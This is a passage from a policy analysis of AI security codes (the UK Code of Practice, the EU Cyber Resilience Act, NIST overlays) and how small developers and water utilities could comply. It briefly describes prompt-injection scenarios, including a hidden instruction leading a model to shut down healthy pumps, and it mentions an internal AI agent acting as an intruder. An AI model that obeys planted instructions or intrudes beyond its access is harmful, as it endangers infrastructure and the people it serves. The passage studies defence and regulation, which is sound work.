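Barrera and colleagues also checked the 13 guidelines in the device code and found that only the ban on default passwords was actionable. That ban later became law. Ministers made the other two legal requirements usable by reducing them to information a manufacturer could publish. The AI Code could be weakened in the same way, because the easiest way to clarify a vague duty is to remove the difficult part.

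### What programmers and AI practitioners know

Developers also need advice in a form they will use. Barrera and colleagues cite research by Acar and colleagues, who found that security guidance for programmers often lacked worked examples and tutorials. In an earlier laboratory experiment, published in 2016, Acar and colleagues asked 54 Android developers to write security-related code under time pressure. Each developer could use only official documentation, only books, only Stack Overflow (a site where programmers answer each other's questions), or any source they liked. The Stack Overflow group wrote less secure code than the documentation and book groups, but the documentation group got less of its code working.

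A programmer with a deadline will probably choose the source that produces working code. An AI code of practice that sets goals without giving examples may therefore lead programmers to worse advice elsewhere.

A second experiment, published in 2017, casts doubt on whether developers can judge when they have done enough. Acar and colleagues gave 256 Python programmers tasks in cryptography. In about a fifth of the tasks where the code worked, the programmers wrongly believed it was secure. If such a developer signed a statement that the software was secure, the statement would be honest but wrong. Both experiments are older than today's AI coding assistants, which can turn a vague provision into a detailed plan in seconds. But the developer still has to judge whether the plan is good enough, and the programmers sometimes got that kind of judgement wrong.

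Practitioners initially knew little about attacks on AI. In a 2020 study, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks. The study predates the spread of language models, so its findings should be treated as historical. When the UK government consulted on its draft Code in 2024, many organisations already deploying AI reported minimal awareness of its particular security risks, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*.

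DSIT's survey from late 2025 covers what businesses do about AI risks, not what their engineers know, and most of those businesses probably buy AI instead of building it. The survey therefore doesn't show whether a machine-learning engineer at a specialist firm knows enough about data poisoning to plan a proper test, though the engineer surely knows more about it than the average office manager.

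### One provision, two developers

Provision 9.1 of the UK Code, for example, sounds simple. Developers shall ensure that every model, application and system they release to operators or end-users has "been tested as part of a security assessment process". Suppose two developers want to follow it properly. One is a five-person firm that adapts an open-weight language model to read maintenance reports and sells the result to water companies. The other is a large laboratory that trains its own general-purpose model and sells access through an API.

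The government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by Sotiropoulos, goes through the provisions one by one and gives examples for four kinds of developer: an organisation that builds a chatbot on another organisation's model, a mid-sized company that adapts a model to detect fraud, a provider of a large language model, and a small organisation that builds an open-access large language model.

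The laboratory fits the third description. For provision 9.1, the guide advises it to test for adversarial robustness, attempts to extract the model, sensitive outputs, memorised data, jailbreaks, and ethical violations and bias. The guide also advises red-teaming exercises with people from several disciplines.

The five-person firm fits none of the four. It adapts a model, like the fraud company, but its model reads language. It is also small, like the open-access developer, but its product is closed. The guide suggests that the small open-access developer cover the same subjects as the laboratory, do some lightweight red teaming, invite help from experts in the open-source community, and publish a summary of the findings. The firm has no such community, and publishing the weaknesses of a system that can affect a water supply would be a bad idea. If the firm covered all the same subjects,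 it would also spend some of its scarce testing time on bias in a tool that reads reports about pumps, although the government had ruled bias outside the Code's scope.

The table marks each point at which the provision leaves a choice.

| What the provision leaves open | The five-person firm | The large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a release | Does a free trial at one water company count? Does every small update? | Does a model that only its own staff use count? |
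| Which attacks to test | The firm decides, perhaps with nobody who has analysed threats to AI before | A specialist team decides |
| Who does the testing | The engineers who built the system, or a paid outsider | An internal red team, outsiders or both |
| How hard the testers try | A list of known attacks, or adaptive attacks for as long as the money lasts | The same choice, with far more computing power |
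| What result is good enough | The firm decides | The laboratory decides |
| What record to keep | A page of notes or a full report | Probably a full report that lawyers have read |
| How to prove compliance | It has to persuade each customer | It can pay for an audit and help to write the method |

#### What counts as a release

The Code's definition of end-users includes a company's own employees, so the Code appears to cover a model that only a laboratory's staff use. But the guide omits the provision's words about operators and end-users, and says only that developers must test what they release. A laboratory that read only the guide could reasonably conclude that an internal model had not been released. The Medicare incident, in which the intruder was an internal OpenAI agent, is a good reason to clarify whether the provision covers internal models.

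The larger issue for the firm is updates, because the Code recommends that developers test a major update as if it were a new model but does not define "major". Suppose, for illustration, that a basic round of testing takes 10 days of staff time. If the firm updates its product every month and every update counts as major, testing takes 120 days a year, about 11% of the 1,100 days that five people work. If only two updates a year count, it takes 20 days, or less than 2%. A laboratory with 2,000 staff could do 50 times as much testing on every monthly release and still use only about 1.4% of its working time.

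#### What counts as a pass

The provision requires developers to test their models but doesn't require a good result. A developer could find that its model obeys half the hidden instructions it reads, record this and release the model anyway. The Code partly addresses this elsewhere by requiring developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve. But it only recommends that developers share their test findings, so an operator such as a water company might receive a warning without the evidence it needs to judge how serious the problem is.

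The guide's examples are optional and developers can meet the Code in other ways, so following the guide does not settle whether a developer complies. The guide also leaves the question of how to verify compliance to standards bodies and the certification industry. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard based on the Code, leaves verification to the companion specification that was unfinished in January 2026.

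Developers may also have to prove compliance continuously. When ETSI (2026) launched another specification, TS 104 008, it argued that one-off audits were no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing, and proposed automated checks that run all the time. A laboratory probably has much of the necessary monitoring already. The firm would have to build and maintain another system, though once it worked it might cost less than repeated audits.

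#### Where the guide helps

The guide is better on what to do. It points to public lists of common attacks and to free testing tools, which is useful because advice can be actionable, according to Barrera and colleagues, if it directs readers to clear steps elsewhere. Its advice also depends on the size of the organisation. A large organisation should adopt a formal risk management framework, but the small open-access team can describe its risk assessments on a wiki page.

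Sotiropoulos's guide supplies some numbers that the Code lacks. The Code requires operators to tell end-users before updating a model, and the guide suggests at least a month's notice, with at least a month to try the new version. Operators can plan around that, but it would be far too slow for an urgent security fix. The guide is less helpful on "regularly", which it defines as anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk, so developers must still decide how often to review their threats.

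### Canada's guide for infrastructure operators

None of the British guide's four scenarios involves industrial controls. Canada has tried writing a guide specifically for infrastructure. In 2023 its federal industry department published a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI (ISED, 2023). Signatories include the AI company Cohere, IBM, the bank CIBC and the payments network Interac. Some of the commitments are extremely broad. Signatories promise, for instance, to develop and use AI in ways that promote "inclusive and sustainable growth", which is too vague for an engineer at a power company to act on.

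Two later documents are meant to make the code easier to apply in daily work. ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* is for organisations that run AI systems, which roughly correspond to the operators in the British Code. It lists activities such as managing cyber security risks, noticing when a model's behaviour drifts, and reporting serious incidents. It also advises managers to work with other companies in their supply chain, because managers may need information that only those companies have.

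In September 2024, a working group of the Canadian Forum for Digital Infrastructure Resilience, which brings together government and industry, went further by publishing a guide for critical infrastructure entities, *Operationalizing the Gen-AI Voluntary Code of Conduct for Canadian Critical Infrastructure Entities*.

A guide written only for infrastructure could give instructions specific enough for an engineer to follow and an inspector to check, whereas a guide for every organisation can only advise monitoring for drift. For example, a guide for water companies could specify that if the demand forecast is wrong by more than a set amount on two evenings running, the control room should schedule the pumps by hand and someone should check the meter archive.

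A drawback of the Canadian approach is that a company has to read a code, a general guide and a sector guide, and the sector guide came out a year after the code. All three are voluntary, and publishing a guide is not evidence that anyone uses it. For a water company with five security staff, one document that covered its own equipment would be more useful than three that it had to combine.

### Skills, suppliers and volunteers

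A developer may need people it does not employ to follow even a clear provision. The Code recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system. The British guide suggests that a small open-access team recruit volunteers and hire experts "if resources allow". It also suggests that the team use public material for staff training. That is realistic, but a self-taught team will tend to test only for the attacks it has read about.

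The five-person firm also depends on a model that somebody else trained. The Code requires the firm to assess the risks of external components and to re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use. These evaluations show how the model behaves during testing, but they do not rule out poisoned training data. Only the original developer could check the data, and it may not have published where the data came from.

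The Code allows an operator to use a poorly documented model if it justifies the choice in writing, for example on the grounds that no other supplier exists. Operators and developers must then assess the risk and add safeguards. This concession is sensible, but it may become routine, because if every leading model came with thin documentation, every operator could write the same justification.

Some models have no company behind them. The Code counts individuals as developers, so a student who adapts and publishes a model would formally have the same duties as a laboratory, including providing security updates "where possible". The UK government concedes that some provisions are "less applicable" to open-source models and refers developers to the guide. But the small open-access developer in the guide is an organisation, which in one example earns money from support contracts. The student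 has no customers or budget and may have no list of who downloaded the model.

While the Code remains voluntary, the student can ignore it. If it became law, the student might stop publishing models or keep publishing them illegally, and neither would make a water company safer. The firm that sells a product built on the student's model is much better able to test it, and has the customer's money to pay for the testing.

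### The same product in Britain and the EU

Suppose the five-person firm is British and sells its maintenance system to one water company in Kent and another in the Netherlands. Most of the security work is the same for both, because the European standard grew out of the British Code. But since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report attacks that exploit weaknesses in their products, a duty with no British equivalent. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page describes this reporting requirement.

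The first difficulty is whether the Act applies. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers "products with digital elements", a broad category of hardware and software that connects directly or indirectly to a device or network. If the Dutch company installs the firm's software on its own servers, the Act almost certainly applies. If the firm offers the system purely as an online service, the Act generally does not apply, although online processing that a product depends on can count as part of that product. The water company might notice no difference between the installed and online versions.

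The table compares what the British Code and the EU Act require of the firm when something goes wrong. The EU deadlines come from *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet by ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency.

| | UK Code | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| What triggers a report | A threat the developer cannot resolve, or a security update | An attacker exploits a vulnerability, or a severe security incident occurs |
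| Who receives it | Operators, who inform end-users | The national incident response team and ENISA |
| First warning | No deadline | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller report | No deadline | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | None | 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller report for an incident |

If the firm found proof at 9 am on Monday 5 October 2026 that a hidden instruction had made the Dutch company's model take healthy pumps out of service, it would have to send the first warning by 9 am on Tuesday and the fuller report by 9 am on Thursday. If it had a fix ready on 15 October, the final report would be due by 29 October.

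This timetable suits an ordinary software flaw, which a manufacturer can patch, but it fits prompt injection poorly. A lawyer could argue that obeying hidden instructions is a known limitation of all language models, not a vulnerability in this product. Even if it counts as a vulnerability, the 14 days start only when a corrective measure is available. Tighter permissions would probably qualify, but a firm waiting for a model that could resist the attack might never have to send a final report. If the firm reported the same event as a severe incident, the final report would be due a month after Thursday's report, with or without a fix.

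#### A strict rule with clear instructions

In other ways, the EU duty is easier to follow than most of the British Code, although it is far stricter. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists every field in the reporting form and the stage at which each becomes compulsory. The first warning requires little more than the type of event, a title, and the names of the manufacturer and product, so a five-person firm could complete it in ten minutes. The fuller report adds the general nature of the problem and what users can do about it.

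Finding out what happened takes longer. *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, who thought the biggest obstacle was "visibility" rather than paperwork, because many companies do not know which third-party components their products contain. Finite State sells help with this problem, but the point is plausible. It applies more strongly to AI, because a firm that adapts somebody else's model cannot list what the model learned, whereas a manufacturer can at least list the software libraries in a product.

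The reporting system also has some minor problems. ENISA advises manufacturers to register only when they have something to report, to spare national teams unnecessary checks, so a small firm will probably first use the platform after the 24-hour period has begun. But the national team's check on who is reporting does not delay the report. A company with no base in the EU reports to the team in the country where its authorised representative is established, so the British firm should know in advance which country that is. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page shows that the agency upgraded the platform on 4 November, less than two months after it opened, and was still updating the instructions.

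According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the reporting duty also covers old products, no matter when they were first sold, and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Manufacturers do not have to search old products for vulnerabilities, but they must report any exploited ones they learn of.

The Act creates a category of "stewards" for organisations, such as foundations, that support the development of open-source software. Stewards have to report only to the extent that they are involved in a product's development, which is much more realistic than treating them as manufacturers. But ENISA's material doesn't make clear when this duty starts. The July factsheet sets it out alongside the manufacturers' duty, while the platform's page says it will apply to stewards "once applicable".

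Many companies did not know about the Act shortly before they had to obey it. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), by the security company Greenbone, cites a survey by the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a higher share than the year before. Greenbone has an interest in alarming its customers, and some of those producers may not sell in the EU. Even so, making a rule legally binding clearly does not guarantee that developers will hear about it, let alone understand it.

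#### How much the overlap costs

The double burden is smaller than it looks. If the firm's Dutch customer has suffered an attack, its Kent customer needs to know the same day, whatever the law requires, and the firm can reuse most of the text it sent to the EU. It would need to send it quickly, because the Kent company has its own deadline for telling its regulator if its service is affected.

Proving compliance will probably cost more. The EU Act's remaining duties, including conformity assessment for new products, start on 11 December 2027 (Skadden, *Get Ready*, 2026), nine days after the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. If the maintenance system counts as high-risk, five people will have to prepare for both at once, while the British customer may ask for evidence under the Code. The firm may have to describe the same safeguards three times.

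### Who gains from flexible rules

Companies that comment on AI security codes tend to ask for flexibility and for rules that match across countries. They also ask for more guidance on implementation, which the UK government's *AI cyber security* describes as an overarching theme of the replies to the 2024 consultation. These requests are compatible, because a company can want freedom to choose its methods and still want to know whether the regulator will accept them.

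The case for international alignment is strong. techUK's *Government responses to call for views* highlights the government's support for internationally agreed requirements, and a small exporter would benefit from them at least as much as techUK's largest members. A laboratory can pay someone to compare the British Code with two EU laws, but at the five-person firm one of the engineers would have to do it. However, governments agree most easily on wording loose enough to suit all of them, so alignment could leave the firm with one vague rule instead of two clear ones.

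Flexibility is harder to judge. The Code, for example, requires "proportionate protections" where model weights could be confidential. A large laboratory can have its security team choose the protections and its lawyers write the justification. A small firm has to guess, copy a larger company or buy advice. Advice costing £10,000 would take 2% of the annual revenue of a firm with sales of £500,000, and a regulator could still disagree with it. To find out what is normal, a regulator will probably look at what the leading laboratories do, so their choices may become the standard for everyone.

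A precise rule can hurt small firms if its drafters have a large company in mind. A code might require that the people who test a model play no part in building it. A large company already has separate teams. In a firm of five, everyone has probably worked on the model, so the firm would have to hire an outsider for every release. A looser rule would let it hire an outsider for major versions and have its engineers test each other's work for the releases in between.

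Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger for AI security. The study of device advice shows that vague guidance is common, but it did not examine whether large manufacturers gained from it. The worked example suggests that this depends on what the code leaves vague. The firm benefits when a code lets it choose between a wiki page and a formal risk framework, because it knows its own size and product. It gains nothing from being unsure whether a monthly update counts as a release, or whether a customer will accept its test results. A large laboratory can survive being wrong about those questions for a year or two, but the firm could lose its only two customers.

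## Ways to make one code both strict and usable

A code can be both strict and easy to follow. Suppose one version of a rule requires the water company to manage its email-reading model's permissions appropriately, while another forbids it to run the model unless separate software blocks every command outside a fixed list. The second version is stricter, and it is also easier for engineers to follow because they know what to build. When advice is vague, as much of the advice on household devices is, better drafting makes it both stricter and easier to follow.

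Strictness and usability conflict when a control is expensive or the rules keep changing. A completely isolated network for model weights could bankrupt a five-person firm, however clearly the code described it. If officials revised a code every month, it might keep pace with new attacks, but small firms would struggle to follow the changes.

### Rules and open-ended duties

Legal scholars have long compared rules with "standards", by which they mean open-ended duties, such as driving at a reasonable speed, rather than technical standards like those ETSI publishes. A rule, such as a limit of 30 miles an hour, specifies beforehand what drivers must do. With an open-ended duty, a court decides what was reasonable after the driver has acted.

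Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually costs more to create than an open-ended duty, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. The open-ended duty usually costs more to use, because people must predict how a court will interpret it, and the court must then decide. People are also more likely to act as lawmakers intended if they can find out cheaply what the law requires.

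A precise rule is worth writing if many firms will use it for a long time. Suppose a regulator spends £500,000 working out exactly how water companies should limit a model's permissions, and the rule saves each company £10,000 a year on advice. If the rule lasts five years, it costs £100,000 a year and pays for itself once 10 companies use it. A list of approved defences against prompt injection might be out of date in six months. If each version also cost £500,000, keeping the list current would cost £1 million a year, and 100 companies would have to make the same saving to cover that.

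Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from when lawmakers settle its content. A long code can therefore be usable if each part is clear, and a very simple rule can be bad. A ban on connecting language models to pumps would be easy to follow, but it would forbid a harmless model that can only switch on a backup pump. It also wouldn't cover the forecasting model, which is not a language model and can do more damage.

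### Why uptake matters as much as strictness

A strict code can achieve less than a simple one if few firms follow it. In an illustrative example, a strict code cuts expected losses from attacks by 60% for firms that follow it properly, but only 30% of firms do. A simpler code cuts those losses by 35%, and 80% of firms follow it.

| Who follows which code | Calculation | Cut in total expected loss |
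|---|---|---|
| Strict code for everyone | 60% × 30% | 18% |
| Simple code for everyone | 35% × 80% | 28% |
| Strict code for operators that carry 70% of the loss, simple code for the rest | (70% × 60% × 75%) + (30% × 35% × 80%) | About 40% |

The strict code beats the simple one only if more than about 47% of firms follow it, since 28% divided by 60% is 46.7%. The mixed arrangement does best, but it assumes that 75% of the most important operators would follow the strict code. That is plausible if they have larger security teams and a regulator who visits. If only 30% of them followed it, the total cut would be 21%, and giving everyone the simple code would work better.

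The calculation also assumes that firms that fall short gain nothing. If they gained a quarter of the benefit instead, the two codes would perform almost equally, with the strict code cutting the total loss by 28.5% and the simple one by about 29.8%. A government therefore cannot tell which code is better without knowing whether the other 70% of firms have done nothing or have nearly complied.

A regulator should measure uptake by how much of the potential loss the firms following the code account for, because counting firms can also mislead. Suppose 5% of firms account for 70% of the potential loss. If 75% of them and about 28% of the others followed the strict code, overall uptake would still be 30%, but the total loss would fall by 36%, instead of the 18% expected if both groups had 30% uptake.

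Attackers could change the result by moving from protected firms to unprotected ones. This would reduce the strict code's benefit more, because that code leaves more firms unprotected. The calculation also omits what firms spend. If they paid for the strict code by cutting other security work, the 60% would be too high.

### Stricter duties where failure would do more harm

The mixed arrangement uses tiers, in which operators have stricter duties if their failure would do more harm. The British telecoms code sets tiers by turnover, and CMMC sets them by the sensitivity of the information a supplier handles. Neither measure would work well for AI in infrastructure. A small power company whose model opens circuit breakers needs stricter rules than a large one that uses a model to draft letters.

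In *Written evidence submitted by Richard Holland*, a security adviser to public bodies and regulated organisations suggested better criteria to the MPs examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in January 2026. They include the organisation's scale, how many others depend on it, how easy its service is to replace, and whether a failure would spread. For the water company, a regulator could ask how many people would lose their supply and how soon staff could restore it by hand.

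Companies will try to keep as much as possible in the lower tier. Holland reports that large organisations separate the computers that need a Cyber Essentials certificate from the rest, which follow looser rules. An attacker can still enter through the less protected computers and move from there to the certified ones. A water company might similarly protect its scheduler well but leave the archive of meter readings in the lower tier, although poisoned readings could cause the same shortage. The strict tier should therefore include every system that can change what the scheduler does.

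### Rules that make firms plan

A regulator can require each firm to analyse its own risks when no short list of controls can cover them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish this approach from rules that prescribe either a technology or a result. They think it suits problems where regulators cannot easily measure the result and firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one technical rule.

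Much of AI security fits that description. A year without a known attack could mean that a company has good security, has been lucky or has failed to notice an attack. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues for management-based regulation of AI generally, on the grounds that fixed barriers are unrealistic. But an inspector can test whether a compromised model can stop the pumps, so a rule about the result works better in that case.

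American food safety is a useful test of rules that make firms plan. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to identify each point where they could control contamination, set a limit there, monitor it and record what they did when something went wrong. A water company could do much the same for its scheduler, listing each place where outside data enters and the reading at which staff should take over.

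The food results were mixed. Depending on the product, Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60% after the change. But when officials reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, they found significant violations in 44, usually an incomplete hazard analysis. The 47 plants were less than 1% of the total and may not have been typical. The Salmonella figures have no comparison group, so incomplete plans may still have helped, or something else may have caused the fall.

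The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could only judge whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans. An AI regulator with a similar backlog would be reviewing plans for models that companies had long since replaced.

Writing a plan also achieves little if the firm would lose money by carrying it out. Massachusetts required companies to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but let them ignore what they found. This approach assumes that firms will find savings they had overlooked. The state partly credited the law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions, although several neighbouring states without such a law also did better than the national average.

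The water company in the earlier example would find none, because the extra security spending would leave it £661,000 worse off. It would write a plan and shelve it unless it expected to pay more than that in penalties. If inspectors caught one shelved plan in ten, the fine would have to exceed £6.6 million. Coglianese, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, cautions that such strategies do not always change firms' performance significantly. A code for infrastructure should require firms to carry out their plans as well as write them.

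### A required result with an approved method

A code can also demand a result and name a method that the regulator will accept as compliance. For the email-reading model, the code might require that the model be unable to cut off the water supply even if it is fully compromised. The accepted method might be a published design for software that blocks every command outside a fixed list, along with a test to show that the software works. As with the EU's presumption of conformity, a company could copy the design and know beforehand that it complied, or use another method and prove that it was as good.

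This design fails if a method stops working but remains approved. For example, if researchers published a way around the blocking software, a company that used it would be unsafe but still compliant. The regulator therefore needs the power to withdraw an approval quickly and set a date for replacing the method. Most companies would probably choose the approved method, so one flaw could expose them all. Approving two methods that work differently would reduce that risk.

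A regulator should not approve any method when none reliably achieves the required result. For example, if it approved a filter as sufficient protection against prompt injection, it would give companies legal cover for a defence that a determined attacker could break.

### NIST's overlays and profile

Writing approved methods is a lot of work for one regulator, but NIST, the American standards agency, is preparing AI security overlays that regulators in other countries could reuse. An overlay adapts NIST's large published catalogue of security controls to a particular use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls" with added guidance.

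NIST plans overlays for five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The water company could use the predictive overlay for its forecasting model and the single-agent one for the model that reads emails. The five-person firm, which matched none of the four examples in the British guide, could start with the overlay for developers.

First, NIST has to finish the overlays. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and had hoped to issue the first public draft around the end of that year. In January 2026 it instead released *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for predictive AI. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), still offered only those two documents when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. The update renamed the project because an executive order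 had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Engineers searching for the old name may have trouble finding it.

NIST is also writing a broader document, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which adds priorities for AI to the outcomes in NIST's general cyber security framework. The preliminary draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks made with AI. Only the first is AI security in the British Code's sense, but one security team may have to handle all three.

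In NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, Megas and colleagues asked reviewers how they would use the document, what format would help and whether to separate its three subjects. The profile also lists a working session on usability that NIST scheduled for May 2026. This is a sensible way to prepare a code, but people who attend such sessions probably know more than the average developer. NIST would learn more by asking engineers at small firms to apply the draft to a real product and watching where they got stuck.

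Both projects are voluntary, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they like. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and people suing a company could still treat the profile as a benchmark. That would be a poor way to make it binding, because companies would learn which parts mattered only after a lawsuit. A regulator could instead adopt a finished overlay and specify which controls are compulsory.

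Shared tests would save money too. If 20 water companies each spent £50,000 designing a test of the same kind of model, they would spend £1 million in total. A common test that cost £200,000 to design and £10,000 for each company to adapt would cost £400,000. Developers might train their models to pass the common test, so the testers should keep some of the attacks secret, replace them regularly and try to invent new ones during each test.

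### Plans that nobody has tried

Holland mainly criticised the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for not clearly separating resilience that an organisation has documented from resilience it has practised. A company may promise to restore a system within four hours without ever having tried. Senior managers often miss practice exercises and then hesitate during a real attack because nobody knows who can make decisions.

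Holland cites Scotland's national security operations centre, which monitors public bodies for attacks. Some of those bodies assumed that central monitoring reduced their need to rehearse responses. When the centre raised an alert, they had not decided who would act on it, which led to delays.

This evidence is one adviser's experience. Holland doesn't say how many organisations had untested plans or how much longer they took to recover, and the Scottish examples are anonymous. But the complaint is easy to believe, and a regulator could check it by asking each operator when it last restored an important system from a backup.

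A duty to recover within a set time answers Holland's criticism, provided the company has to demonstrate the recovery. Most other ways of making a code easier to follow do not. A company can be in the right tier, use an approved configuration and meet every deadline without knowing whether its control room can work without the scheduler. A management plan has the same weakness unless the regulator requires the company to rehearse it.

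Suppose testers feed false pressure readings to the forecasting model when the reservoir has six hours of water left, with engineers standing by to protect the supply. Switching to manual control takes an hour. Two control rooms could have the same written plan, yet one might notice the false readings after two hours and have three hours to spare, while the other notices after five and has none.

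#### Independent testers

Banks already undergo demanding tests of this kind. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme uses testers who imitate real attackers, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires certain financial firms to run similar tests at least every three years. Water companies usually have less money and fewer security staff than large banks, so a regulator might reserve full tests for the strictest tier and give other operators a simpler exercise.

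Testers also need some independence from the company. Coglianese and Lazer warn that auditors whom a firm chooses and pays probably have a reason to be slightly lenient. A regulator could assign the testers and charge the company. Where outside audits are voluntary, the regulator could at least start its inspections with the firms that decline them, since those firms may have more to hide.

Even a well-run exercise needs some agreement on what a good response looks like. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people met in May to discuss incidents involving AI. Their findings pointed to future work on NIST's general incident response guidelines and on resources to help model developers prepare. Companies can practise switching a model off before this work is done.

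Holland would prefer exercises to a separate compliance framework for AI. Operators would practise suspending, retraining, rolling back or replacing a model. Such exercises are a good idea for the water company, but they do not replace a code for developers. An exercise may show that control-room staff can cope with a poisoned model without revealing that the developer never recorded where the model's training data came from.

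### Protection for firms that find their own weaknesses

A company that tests its own system thoroughly creates evidence that others can use against it, so it may have more to hide as it learns more about the system. Coglianese and Lazer see the same problem in food safety, where firms had little reason to write down a hazard that inspectors were unlikely to find, especially if it was expensive to fix.

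Legal protection can make honesty less risky. American governments have tried to reassure companies that their internal environmental audits will generally not be used against them. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 goes further, giving companies a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Holland wants protection for companies that act quickly and in good faith during an attack, for example by shutting down a system without waiting for legal advice.

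Broad protection from liability would weaken the pressure to prevent attacks. A water company with a complete set of documents might escape liability even if it had never tested its controls, and its customers would bear the loss. Under a narrower, safer rule, the regulator could promise not to fine a company for a weakness that the company had found, reported and begun to fix on an agreed timetable. The company would still have to complete the repair and compensate anyone it had harmed. To qualify, it should also have passed a recent exercise, so that paperwork alone would not be enough.

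### When the rules start and when they change

Phased dates give companies time to hire staff and change their systems. In the illustrative calculation, the simple code cuts the most important operators' losses by 28%. The strict code would cut them by 18% if the government imposed it before companies were ready and only 30% followed it, but by 45% once 75% could follow it. Starting with the simple code therefore makes sense, but each unnecessary year of delay in moving to the strict code means cutting losses by 28% instead of 45%.

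The dates must also allow for the number of qualified testers, who may be as scarce as CMMC's assessors. If 60 operators need a test and ten teams can each do three a year, the first round will take two years. Operators that pass before the deadline could be allowed to wait longer before their next test. They would then still benefit from passing early if the government suspended the deadline, as it did with CMMC.

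The same conflict arises over how often to revise a code, because frequent revision helps it keep up with attackers but gives firms less stable rules. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. But if the five-person firm needed 20 working days to absorb each revision, yearly revisions would take less than 2% of its staff time and quarterly revisions about 7%.

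A code can reduce this burden by keeping the duties that should last in its main text and moving the details that will change to an annex. The duties to limit permissions, keep a manual way to run the service and record changes to data could stay the same for five years. The annex could list the attacks that testers must try. A new edition could come out on the same date each year, with an emergency procedure for adding a serious new attack between editions.

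NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI already appears in dated editions. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the newest one, which concentrates on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. A British annex could name a particular edition, so that developers knew which attacks to test for before a release. If it referred to "the latest edition", an American agency could change British companies' duties without any British official agreeing. Naming an edition avoids that, but someone in Britain must then review each new one, or the code will become as outdated as the NIST requirements in CMMC.
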